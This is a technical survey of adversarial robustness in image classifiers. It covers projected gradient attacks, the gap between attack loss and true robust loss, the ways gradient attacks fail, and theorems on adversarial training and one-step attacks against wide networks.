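# Whether iterative gradient attacks can fail against networks trained on surrogate robust losses

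## Robust losses, their surrogates and the ways an attack can fail

A neural network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known of this effect for more than a decade, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision. The usual remedy is to search for harmful changes during training and teach the network to withstand them. Engineers then test the finished network with a similar search. The standard search is projected gradient ascent or descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input in whatever direction raises the network's loss, a measure of how badly the network is doing. If PGD finds no harmful change, either none exists or PGD missed it.

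### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K scores, s_1 to s_K, and predicts the class with the highest score. The correct class is y. The attacker may replace x with any point in a perturbation set B(x), usually a ball of radius ε around x. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a cube containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, it contains every input within straight-line distance ε of x. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and the most common test lets the attacker change each number by up to 8/255 of its range.

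An adversarial example is a point in B(x) that the network misclassifies even though it classifies x correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) makes the second condition explicit, since an input that the network already misclassifies does not need to be attacked.

The 0-1 loss equals 1 if the network misclassifies a point and 0 otherwise. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error. A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which it correctly classifies every point of B(x). Computing it requires finding the smallest margin over each ball, which is NP-hard for neural networks, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

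### Cross-entropy and the min-max problem

The 0-1 loss is useless to a method that follows gradients. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes, so its slope gives no direction to move in. Training therefore minimises something smooth in its place, most often the cross-entropy

L(x, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(s_i − s_y)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes i. If the network errs at x, some wrong score is at least as high as s_y, one term of the sum is at least 1, and L is at least log 2, about 0.69. Divided by log 2, then, cross-entropy never lies below the 0-1 loss, and pushing it down far enough removes errors.

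The reverse doesn't hold once there are more than two classes. A network can classify x correctly while all K scores nearly tie, and L is then close to log K, which is 2.30 for ten classes. A cross-entropy between log 2 (0.69) and 2.30 therefore does not determine whether a ten-class network has made a mistake. With two classes, L exceeds log 2 exactly when the margin is negative.

To make a network robust, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed a min-max problem:

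minimise over the weights θ the average, over the data, of max L(x′, y) for x′ in B(x).

The goal is to minimise the robust loss. A small enough value would guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented. If the largest cross-entropy anywhere in B(x) is below 0.69, then B(x) contains no adversarial example. The inner maximum is difficult to find because the loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the input, so gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum lower than the global one.

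Adversarial training replaces the maximum with an attack. For each training input, it runs the attack on the current network and updates the weights to lower the loss at the point the attack returns. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack finds the true maximiser, because the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the maximiser. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, note that the theorem does not strictly apply to an attack that only approximates the maximum, though the procedure tends to work in practice.

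### The PGD update

Let δ be the current perturbation, so that the network sees x + δ, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at that point. For the ℓ∞ ball, one step of PGD with step size α is

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g)),

where the clip cuts every coordinate back to the range from −ε to ε. For the ℓ2 ball it is

δ ← Π(δ + α·g/‖g‖),

where Π leaves a vector of length at most ε alone and shrinks a longer one to length ε. Attacks on images also keep each pixel within its legal range. The two updates follow one rule. Among all moves of size at most α, measured in the norm that defines the ball, each picks the move that raises the loss fastest to first order. Taking a single ℓ∞ step of size ε from x itself gives an older and cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method.

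Both updates discard the length of the gradient. Maini and colleagues give the reason: at the unperturbed input the gradient is typically too small for plain gradient steps to get anywhere. After the normalisation a gradient of one billionth moves the input as far as a gradient of one. A gradient of exactly zero is another matter. Its sign is zero, and δ stays where it was. (The ℓ2 formula would divide zero by zero; an implementation that guards against this also stays put.)

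In its simplest form, PGD starts at δ = 0 and uses a fixed step size. This procedure is deterministic, so if the search returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same cycle indefinitely. Doldo and colleagues therefore stop the search when it revisits a point. The common alternative draws the starting point uniformly from the ball. An evaluation may repeat the search from many such starts and count the input as broken if any run causes an error. The number of steps needed varies widely. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, Doldo and colleagues found that the attack needed a median of three steps to cause a misclassification, but some images needed thousands.

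Random starts also matter in training. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that training against an attack with a fixed start can produce a network whose loss is shallow where the attack begins and steep a short distance away.

### Three things called a surrogate

The literature uses the word "surrogate" for at least three substitutions, and they have different consequences.

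One surrogate is the smooth loss that replaces the 0-1 loss. In ordinary classification, minimising many common smooth losses also minimises the error rate. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) characterises the losses that keep this property when an attacker can perturb every input, and finds a substantially smaller class.

The attack loss replaces the maximum over B(x) with the loss at the point that a given attack returns, averaged over the data. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) call this the "surrogate loss" in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Their definition includes an attack that leaves x unchanged, in which case the attack loss is the ordinary training loss.

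A certified bound also replaces the maximum, but from the other side. It is a provable upper limit on the robust loss, which one computes without attacking anything. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, starts from the range of values each input coordinate can take, works out a range for every unit in the next layer, and carries on to the scores. The final ranges cover every score the attacker could bring about and usually many that are out of reach. Pairing the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the others then gives a loss at least as bad as the worst real one. (Work on attacks that transfer between networks also speaks of a "surrogate model", meaning a stand-in network on which the attacker practises. That is a further use of the word.)

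For a fixed network and a fixed choice of smooth loss, the three quantities come in a fixed order:

attack loss ≤ robust loss ≤ certified bound.

An attack returns some point of B(x), and the loss there can't exceed the maximum. Accuracies run the other way:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof rules out adversarial examples. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that a particular attack fails to turn into errors. Salvatore and colleagues explain that it is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack, perhaps one not yet found, might cause more errors.

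A network's true robust accuracy lies between its verified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so the closer these two figures are, the more precisely we know it. Melis and colleagues trained two networks of the same design for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested both with AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and one random search. The network trained partly on a certified bound classified 36.69% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, and a verifier proved 35.84% safe, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The adversarially trained network did better under attack, at 41.99%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. Its true robust accuracy might be close to 42% or a good deal lower, because a timeout does not establish whether an image is safe.

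The same ordering makes adversarial training harder to interpret than certified training. The robust loss cannot exceed a certified bound, so lowering the bound limits the robust loss. Lowering the attack loss gives no such guarantee, because it can fall either when the robust loss falls or when the attack gets worse at finding the maximum on this particular network, which widens the gap between the two losses. Gradient descent on the attack loss does not inherently favor reducing the robust loss over weakening the attack.

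### Why an attack finds nothing

Suppose PGD runs on an input and the network correctly classifies every point PGD visits. In the best case, this is because B(x) contains no adversarial example. No attack can then succeed, and training has worked as intended on that input.

An attack can also fail when an adversarial example exists but the search doesn't reach it. The gradient may vanish, the search may settle on a poor local maximum or enter a loop, or the attacker may stop too early. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) sorts such failures by cause. Some come from the network and the loss, as when a layer has no usable derivative or the network adds noise to its own computation. Others come from running the attack badly, and the paper cites two published defences whose original tests used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Failures caused by the network are usually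 called gradient masking, whether or not the designer intended them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as defeating attacks by making the gradient useless, whether it is too small, too noisy or points in the wrong direction.

A gradient attack can fail simply because the network is very confident. When a network is very sure of the right answer, its cross-entropy is almost zero, and so is the gradient. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that, for a CIFAR-10 network trained without explicit regularisation, the gradient had a size of 2.07 on inputs where the fast gradient sign method succeeded and 0.03 on inputs where it failed. A black-box attack, which doesn't use the network's gradients, lowered the accuracy further than the gradient attack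 did, so some inputs that had withstood the gradient attack were still vulnerable.

An attack can also fail when its search succeeds, because a point with high loss may still be classified correctly. Finlay and Oberman (2019) note in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* that maximising the loss "does not force misclassification". Suppose there are ten classes and the loss has two peaks within the ball. At one peak, all the scores nearly tie, the correct class is barely ahead, and the cross-entropy is 2.2. At the other, one wrong class is slightly ahead of the correct one, the remaining eight are far behind, and the cross-entropy is 0.8. Only the lower peak is an adversarial example. More steps and restarts make this failure more likely, since a better search finds the higher peak more reliably. It helps to maximise a different function, such as the margin with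 its sign reversed, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

An attack can also appear to fail because its implementation returns the wrong point. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last point of the search instead of the best one, so they could discard an adversarial example found earlier in the search.

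### A search that never moves

A function of one variable is enough to show a complete stall. Let the input be x = 0, let the attacker choose any point of [−1, 1], and let a two-class network have the margin

f(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.9).

A network with a single hidden unit can compute a margin f(x) that stays at 1 until x = 0.9, then drops steeply, crossing zero at x = 0.95 and reaching −1 at x = 1. Every point above 0.95 is an adversarial example.

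PGD from x = 0 doesn't find them. The margin is flat there, so the gradient of the loss and its sign are both zero, and the input never moves. With two classes the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−f)), so the attack loss is 0.31, while the robust loss, reached at x = 1, is 1.31. Interval bound propagation is exact in this case. It bounds x − 0.9 between −1.9 and 0.1, the hidden unit between 0 and 0.1, and f between −1 and 1, which gives a certified bound of 1.31. Changing the attack's loss would not help, because the margin is as flat as the cross-entropy at x = 0.

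A random start helps somewhat. It lands above 0.9 with probability 0.1/2, or 5%, and from there the gradient leads to x = 1. Random guessing without the gradient would hit an adversarial example 2.5% of the time, so the gradient only doubles the chance of success. Twenty restarts succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.

That is tolerable in one dimension. Suppose instead that the input has d coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and that x in the formula is the smallest of them, so all d must exceed 0.9 before the margin changes. The chance of success per start is then 0.05 to the power d. With two coordinates it is 1 in 400, and twenty restarts succeed about 5% of the time. With ten it is roughly 1 in 10 trillion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found that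 the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, but they acknowledged that this could not rule out isolated, much higher peaks. On the ten-coordinate function, the same experiment would almost certainly produce 100,000 identical losses of 0.31.

Researchers have ways to catch a stalled attack. Pintor and colleagues flag any input at which the gradient is exactly zero. They also rerun the attack with no limit on ε. An attack that fails even then must be broken, because the input space contains points of every class. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds random sampling of the ball, which should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. All three checks catch the failure on the one-dimensional function, but adding 0.01·x to f is enough to get past the first two. The gradient at 0 is then no longer zero, and PGD follows it left to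 x = −1, where the network is still correct. Without a limit on ε, the search continues left and finds an error beyond x = −100, so the attack appears to work. PGD within the ball still misses the adversarial examples near x = 1, and in ten dimensions random sampling would miss them too.

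## The theorem that adversarial training defeats its own attack

A network trained against PGD should at least withstand PGD, and in 2019 Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks. They remarked that if training uses projected gradient ascent, the theorem guarantees that this attack "cannot successfully attack the learned network". This is correct under the theorem's conditions, but the proof also holds for attacks that never find an adversarial example, so it does not show that the network has no adversarial examples.

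### What the theorem states

The network has H layers of m ReLU units each (a ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise). It outputs a single number f(θ, x), whose sign is the prediction when there are two classes. The weights θ start at random values, and training changes only the H square matrices between the input and output layers. All inputs, perturbed or not, lie on the unit sphere. The loss ℓ must be smooth and convex in the network's output, with a bounded slope. The logistic loss meets these conditions.

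The attack is a rule A, which Gao and colleagues call a perturbation function. It takes the current weights and a training input x and returns some point of the perturbation set B(x). The definition asks nothing else of it. The attack loss over n training points is

L_A(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(θ, A(θ, x_i)), y_i),

and the robust loss L_*(θ) is the same average with the worst point of each B(x_i) in place of the one A returns.

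Each step of adversarial training lowers the loss at the points A returns and then, in this version, projects the weights back into a small region around their starting values. (This is also projected gradient descent, but it changes the weights, whereas the attack changes the input.) The region, N(R), contains all weights for which each trained matrix is within R/√m of its starting value, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. A starting matrix has a size of about √(2m) by the same measure, so each matrix can change by at most a fraction of roughly R/(1.4m). This fraction is very small in a wide network, but many small changes can still add up to a different output.

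Let θ* be the weights in N(R) with the lowest robust loss, and choose a tolerance τ. Theorem 4.1 requires a width of at least the order of R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, and also of at least the order of d², where d is the number of input coordinates. With a suitably small step size, and with high probability over the random start, training for about R²H²/τ² steps then gives

min over steps t of L_A(θ_t) ≤ L_*(θ*) + τ.

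The guarantee applies to the best network reached during training, which may not be the last. This is a minor obstacle in practice, because training computes the attack loss at every step and an engineer can keep the weights with the lowest loss. The required width is a bigger obstacle. With R = H = 1 and τ = 0.01, and ignoring the constants that the theorem does not specify, it is 10¹⁴ units per layer, rising to 10³⁰ for ten layers. The required number of steps is more modest, about 10,000 for one layer.

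### Why the proof does not need a good attack

A very wide network is almost a linear function of its weights near its random starting point, though it is still a complicated function of its input. A convex loss applied to a linear function is convex, so for any fixed input the loss is nearly convex in the weights. Gradient descent works well on convex functions.

Convergence proofs for ordinary training need this only at the n training inputs. An attack can return any point of a perturbation set, so Gao and colleagues prove it for every point of the sphere. They cover the sphere with a fine, finite net of points. To handle inputs between those points, they show that a small shift of the input has the same effect on the rest of the network as a small change to the first trained matrix.

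This still leaves a difficulty. The points at which training evaluates the loss change at every step, and a tiny change in the weights can make the attack jump from one point to another, so L_A need not even be continuous. The proof gets around this with online learning, the theory of repeated decisions against an opponent. In round t the learner commits to weights θ_t. The opponent then presents a loss function L_t, which here is the average loss at the points A(θ_t, x_i), treated as a function of the weights with those points held fixed. The learner pays L_t(θ_t), which is exactly the attack loss, and takes a gradient step of size α. Near-convexity gives

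‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2α·(L_t(θ_t) − L_t(θ*)) + a small error.

Whenever the learner's loss is noticeably higher than the loss of θ* on the same points, the step brings the weights closer to θ*. The distance starts out small and can't fall below zero, so this can't happen in many rounds. Over T rounds, the average excess loss is at most the initial squared distance divided by 2αT, plus an error term, and at least one round has an excess loss no higher than the average.

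The last step replaces L_t(θ*) with a bound that does not depend on the attack. The points that A returned lie in the perturbation sets, so the loss of θ* on them is at most its worst-case, or robust, loss, which gives L_t(θ*) ≤ L_*(θ*). This inequality holds however well or badly the attack chose the points. The proof uses the robust loss only here, and only for θ*, a network that training may never reach.

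The theorem therefore compares two networks by different measures. The network θ* has a low loss everywhere in the perturbation sets (if the region contains such a network), while the trained network has a low loss at one point in each set.

For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, Gao and colleagues also prove convergence without projecting the weights. This is possible because, by the same inequality, the distance to θ* can grow appreciably only in rounds where the attack loss is already close to L_*(θ*) or below it. If the weights end up far from θ*, some earlier round must therefore have produced a network with an attack loss that low.

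### What a small attack loss rules out

With labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f)), which is at least log 2, or 0.693, on every misclassified point. If the mean attack loss is 0.01, the attack causes errors on at most 0.01/0.693, or 1.44%, of the training points. On a training set of 50,000 images, that is at most 721 images, so the network is hard to fool with this attack on these images.

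The figure also depends on θ* having a small robust loss. If the best network in the region had a robust loss of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.01 would still allow an attack loss of 0.51, and the network could be fooled on up to 74% of the training points.

The theorem also relies on the attacker using exactly the attack used in training. The attack A returns one point per input, and the attack loss depends only on that point. If training used PGD that returns its last point, PGD that returns the best point it visited is a different A. So is PGD with twenty steps if training used ten, or PGD on the margin if training used cross-entropy.

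Restarts also make a large difference. Gao and colleagues note that their analysis extends to attacks with a random component, such as a random starting point. Suppose training used one random start and reduced the average attack loss to 0.01. A single new start then fools at most 1.44% of the training points on average. If every point has the same 1.44% chance of being fooled by each new start, which the theorem allows, fifty starts will fool 1 − 0.9856⁵⁰ of them, or about 52%.

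An engineer can cover several attacks by having A run a fixed list of them and return whichever point has the highest loss. The theorem also applies to this rule, so a small L_A limits the damage from every attack on the list, but it does not bound the damage from other attacks. L_A would equal L_* only if A returned the true worst point of every perturbation set.

### Training with an attack that does nothing

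If A is the identity, which returns x unchanged, adversarial training is just ordinary training. Theorem 4.1 still holds, and it then implies that ordinary training of a very wide network reaches a training loss at most τ above the best robust loss in the region. This is unsurprising, since a network that fits all perturbed inputs also fits the unperturbed ones.

Any conclusion about PGD training that follows from the theorem alone must also hold for ordinary training, because the statement and proof are the same for both. If the theorem alone implied that PGD training produces robust networks, it would imply that ordinary training does too.

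Both proofs and experiments show that ordinary training often does not produce robust networks. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies wide networks in the same nearly linear regime. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the mathematical object that describes a wide network near its starting point. The networks attain the best worst-case error rate that any method could if training stops early, but when training continues until they fit the data exactly, their adversarial risk, a measure of worst-case error on new inputs, can grow without limit.

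Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of patches. A few patches carry a strong feature of the correct class, and many carry a weak one that a small perturbation can replace with the weak feature of another class. Li and Li prove that ordinary training mainly teaches the network the weak features, which leaves it open to attack, and that training on one-step adversarial examples shifts the network to the strong ones.

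The two losses can be far apart on the flat-then-steep function where PGD never moved. Multiplying its margin by 4.6 lowers the loss at x = 0, and therefore the attack loss, to 0.01, while raising the loss at x = 1 to 4.61. If every training point looked like this, the attack loss would be 0.01 and the attack would fool none of them, even though every point would have an adversarial example. The theorem doesn't address whether training would actually lead there.

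Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the guarantee covers only the perturbation function used in training, and they leave a larger family of attacks to future work. Other passages are less careful, such as the abstract, which concludes that adversarial training "finds a robust classifier" without the qualifier "under a given attack algorithm" that appears in the body of the paper.

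Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) adopt the stronger reading in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They describe the result as showing that the robust loss comes close to zero and that the attack is nearly optimal at solving the inner maximisation. Neither claim follows from the result. Near-optimality would mean that L_A is close to L_* at the trained network, and the proof contains no comparison of the two there.

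The guarantee also covers only the training set. Gao and colleagues observe that widening a network reduces its adversarial training loss but helps much less on new inputs. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) addresses that problem by deriving generalisation guarantees for wide networks under both ordinary and adversarial training.

### A robust network near initialization

Theorem 4.1 is only useful if L_*(θ*) is small, which requires a robust network to exist within the region N(R). Gao and colleagues prove this separately for two-layer networks. The neural tangent kernel defines a family of functions that very wide networks can approximate with small changes to their weights. Gao and colleagues assume that this family contains a function that is nearly correct throughout every perturbation set. A finite network's random hidden units act as a sample from which such a function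 can be rebuilt, so a wide enough network has weights near its starting point with a robust loss below τ. Combined with the convergence theorem, this result implies that adversarial training can bring the attack loss below any chosen level.

(The existence result is for losses that vanish when the output equals the label. The logistic loss does not: at an output of 1 and a label of 1 it is still 0.31. But one can scale up a robust function until its margins reach 4.6, and its logistic loss is then 0.01.)

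For one activation, the squared ReLU, Gao and colleagues drop the assumption and derive the width explicitly. It grows like (1/τ)^(d+1), which is exponential in the number of input coordinates, d. The width grows this fast because random sampling controls the average error over the sphere, while robustness needs a limit on the largest error. A function with bounded slope that is wrong by τ at one point is also wrong in a small neighbourhood of it, with a volume of about τ^d. The average error must therefore be even smaller than τ^d to rule out a single bad point. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a width of about 10³⁰⁷³, ignoring constants.

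Robustness requires some extra capacity. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If a family can fit any n well-separated points and a ball around each, under any labelling, its VC dimension is at least of order n·d, where d is the input dimension. A VC dimension of about n·log n is enough to fit the points alone. The n·d bound is only linear in d, and the exponential width came from the method of proof.

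Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed it in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*. They consider two-layer ReLU networks, do not project the weights, and assume that the training points are well separated. If any two points are at least δ apart and the attacker can move each by at most ρ, the separation parameter γ can be as large as δ(δ − 2ρ). A width polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ) then suffices, and the number of training steps is polynomial in (n/τ)^(1/γ).

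Their proof constructs the robust function directly. For each training point x_i, take a polynomial q of the inner product between x_i and the input x. Choose q to be close to 1 when x lies within ρ of x_i and close to 0 when x lies near any other training point. The sum

f*(x) = Σ y_i·q(⟨x_i, x⟩)

then gives approximately the right label throughout every ball, much as a nearest-neighbour rule would. A polynomial of low degree is easy for a wide network to imitate with small weight changes.

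The linear approximation to the network must also hold at every input the attacker could choose. With the usual estimates of how often it fails, guaranteeing this would again require a width exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues show that the approximation fails at any fixed input with probability about exp(−m^(1/3)), which is small enough that polynomial width suffices for the whole set of inputs.

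The separation assumption matters a great deal because the width is still exponential in 1/γ. Zhang and colleagues estimate that random points in high dimension lie about 1.22 apart and that practical attacks move them by at most 0.05, which allows a γ of 1.38 and an exponent 1/γ of 0.73. If the closest two points were only 0.3 apart, γ would be 0.06 and the exponent 17. Among 500 sampled CIFAR-10 training images, they found few with a very near neighbour, and they note that one could drop those few and accept them as errors.

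Even for well-separated data, the polynomial bound on width can have a very high exponent, because the width has to grow with the coefficients of q. The degree of q can reach D = (24/γ)·ln(48n/τ), and the proof limits its coefficients only to about 2^(6D), or (48n/τ)^(100/γ).

Zhang and colleagues' central inequality still bounds the attack loss of the trained networks in terms of the worst-case loss of a comparison network. They point this out, although their abstract refers only to "low robust training loss". Their attack can also be any rule that stays within the ball, so the identity map, which leaves every input unchanged, is again allowed.

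### Theorems that bound the robust loss itself

To show that a low attack loss implies a low robust loss, one has to bound the difference between the two at the trained network. Later theorems do this by restricting the model, the loss, the training method or the data.

For a linear classifier the difference disappears. If the score is w·x and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, the worst perturbation shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, and the robust loss has a closed form:

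log(1 + exp(−y·w·x + ε·‖w‖₁)),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. One step of the fast gradient sign method finds this perturbation, as Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, confirm. A bound on the attack loss is then a bound on the robust loss.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses this to analyse adversarial logistic regression. If some linear classifier separates the data under all their perturbations, the robust loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, for any constant step size. Earlier work needed step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

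But the rate depends on the data, and no budget of steps is enough for every data set. For any ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a separable data set on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the step size. It consists of a single point with one coordinate of 2 and 16T⁴ further coordinates of 1/(4T²). For T = 1,000 that is 16 trillion coordinates. The attacker can reverse the sign of every small coordinate, so their weights keep jumping back and forth across zero, and together they add enough to ‖w‖₁ to cancel the progress on the large one. (Gao and colleagues' fixed number of steps doesn't conflict with this. They keep all perturbed inputs on the unit sphere, whereas an ℓ∞ perturbation in so many dimensions is extremely long.)

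Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, cover deep networks but assume that the loss is strongly concave over the perturbation set. Such a loss has only one peak, so gradient ascent cannot settle on the wrong one. The flat-then-steep function above violates this assumption, as does any loss with several local maxima. Their smoothness conditions also exclude ReLU units. Under these conditions, they bound the average squared gradient of the robust loss during training. The bound shows that training approaches a point where the robust loss is nearly level, up to an error that depends on how accurately the attack maximizes the loss, but the robust loss could still be high there.

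Training on a certified bound avoids the problem. Wang and colleagues prove that training a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network on interval bounds reaches zero certified error on the training set with high probability. Each training point's ball then provably contains no adversarial example, which Gao and colleagues' theorem does not establish. However, the largest ε that Wang and colleagues' theorem allows shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of training points, and for larger ε their analysis gives no guarantee at any width.

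Li and Li's proof depends on dividing the data's features into strong, sparse ones and weak, dense ones, which is at best a simplified picture of real photographs. On their patch images, training against a single gradient step on the score of the correct class is enough to suppress the weak features. The trained network then classifies the training images correctly under every perturbation within the radius, including those the one-step attack would not have found. Other networks trained against a single gradient step are not always this robust.

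Haldar and Song replace PGD with a second neural network trained to produce perturbations. They prove that networks can approximate the ideal attack arbitrarily closely, and they derive rates at which the adversarial loss converges as the training set grows. The approximation result shows that a good attack network exists, but not that training will find it. That again depends on whether gradient optimization succeeds, this time over the attack network's weights instead of the input.

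Ordinary training can also produce robustness in special cases. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that plain gradient descent on a ReLU network with two hidden units approaches the best possible robust margin. The remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

The three analyses from 2026 concern true robustness, but for a linear model, for networks trained without an attack, and for a network with two hidden units. None shows that PGD finds a close to worst-case perturbation for a deep network trained with PGD. Mianjy and Arora prove a partial result, that PGD makes progress on a particular two-layer network.

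## Wide networks near initialization that one gradient step defeats

Researchers have proved that a single gradient step, short compared with the input, is enough to attack a network whose weights are random or have moved only slightly from random values. One of these theorems also covers adversarially trained networks, so it seems to contradict the theorem that adversarial training defeats the attack used in training.

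### Random networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first such result for perturbations measured in Euclidean distance. Their networks have random Gaussian weights and layers that are each much narrower than the one before. For any input x with d coordinates, fixed before the weights are drawn, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output for almost every draw. The theorem assumes nothing about the data, so it applies even to tasks that some other network could perform robustly.

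Daniely and Schacham's attack takes infinitely small steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that a single ordinary step suffices, without requiring narrowing layers. For ReLU units, their theorem covers widths from about d·log²d up to about exp(d^0.24). They also tested 100 random networks on 100 inputs each. With one hidden layer and both d and the width above 50, a gradient step flipped the output's sign in every case. That result alone is weak evidence, because the search allowed steps that can be longer than the input when d is 50. The stronger evidence is that the average step size needed stayed about constant as d grew, while the length of the inputs grew like √d.

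Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The relative size of the perturbation is still of order 1/√d, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth. When the depth grows polynomially with d, however, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a one-step theorem for a broader choice of hidden units, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies convolutional networks.

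### Why one step is enough

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_s·max(0, w_s·x),

where each a_s is +1 or −1 at random and each coordinate of w_s is a standard normal variable. Let x have length 1.

The output f(x) is small. Its positive and negative terms largely cancel, so their sum grows only like √m, which the factor 1/√m offsets. For a wide network, f(x) is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.71.

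The gradient with respect to x is the sum of a_s·w_s over the active units, divided by √m. About half the units are active and each w_s has length about √d, so the gradient is long, about √(d/2). The output can still be small because f(x) is the inner product of x with the gradient, and in high dimension a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The attacker can move along the gradient instead of along x.

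A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so the gradient has a length of 19.8. If the gradient stayed constant, a move of 0.71/19.8 = 0.036, or 3.6% of the image's length, would bring a typical output of 0.71 down to zero.

The gradient changes along the way because some units switch on or off. Suppose the attacker doubles the step to 0.071, aiming for an output of −0.71, a fall of 1.41. For a direction chosen independently of the weights, the chance that a given unit switches is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by π, which is 2.3%. Those units change the gradient by about √(0.023 × 784), or 4.2, which is 21% of its length. A 21% error in the gradient can reduce the fall by at most 0.30, so the output ends at −0.41 or lower and its sign still flips. In higher dimensions the step is shorter and the gradient changes proportionally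 less.

The real step depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues must show that the gradient is stable in every direction at once, which they do using a fine net of directions and displacements. The error terms grow with the logarithm of the width, which is why the width has an upper limit. For ReLU units they also note that the attacker could step along Σ a_s·w_s, a direction that does not depend on the input.

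### Trained networks that stay close to their start

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether trained networks keep this nearly linear behaviour. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) answered this question for two-layer ReLU networks of the form above. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network remains almost linear in them.

Fix an input x of length 1, then draw the starting weights. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − γ, one gradient step flips the sign of f for every network in which each w_s lies within C₀/√m of its starting value. The step is

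δ = η∇f(x), with |η| = C₂/‖∇f(x)‖²,

and its length is O(1/√d). The width must satisfy

max(d^2.4, C₃·log(1/γ)) ≤ m ≤ C₄·exp(d^0.24).

The constants C₀ to C₄ do not depend on m or d.

The guarantee covers all these networks simultaneously. If each of the m units moves by at most C₀/√m, the output changes by at most C₀, whatever the directions. A unit can switch at x only if w_s·x was within C₀/√m of zero at initialization. The random initialization alone determines which units these are, and there are only on the order of √m of them, so the gradient keeps a length of at least √d/4. The argument doesn't depend on whether the final weights came from ordinary training, PGD training, or a deliberate search for the most robust network in the neighbourhood. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues state that the result holds for adversarial training.

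Adversarial training also cannot succeed in this neighbourhood through gradient masking (making the gradient useless to an attacker), because every network there has a gradient that leads to an adversarial example.

The theorem concerns one input at a time, but a corollary extends it to any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere. On average, the attack fails on at most a fraction γ of inputs, so by Markov's inequality, the probability that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most 10γ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the neighbourhood has a robust error of at least 90%.

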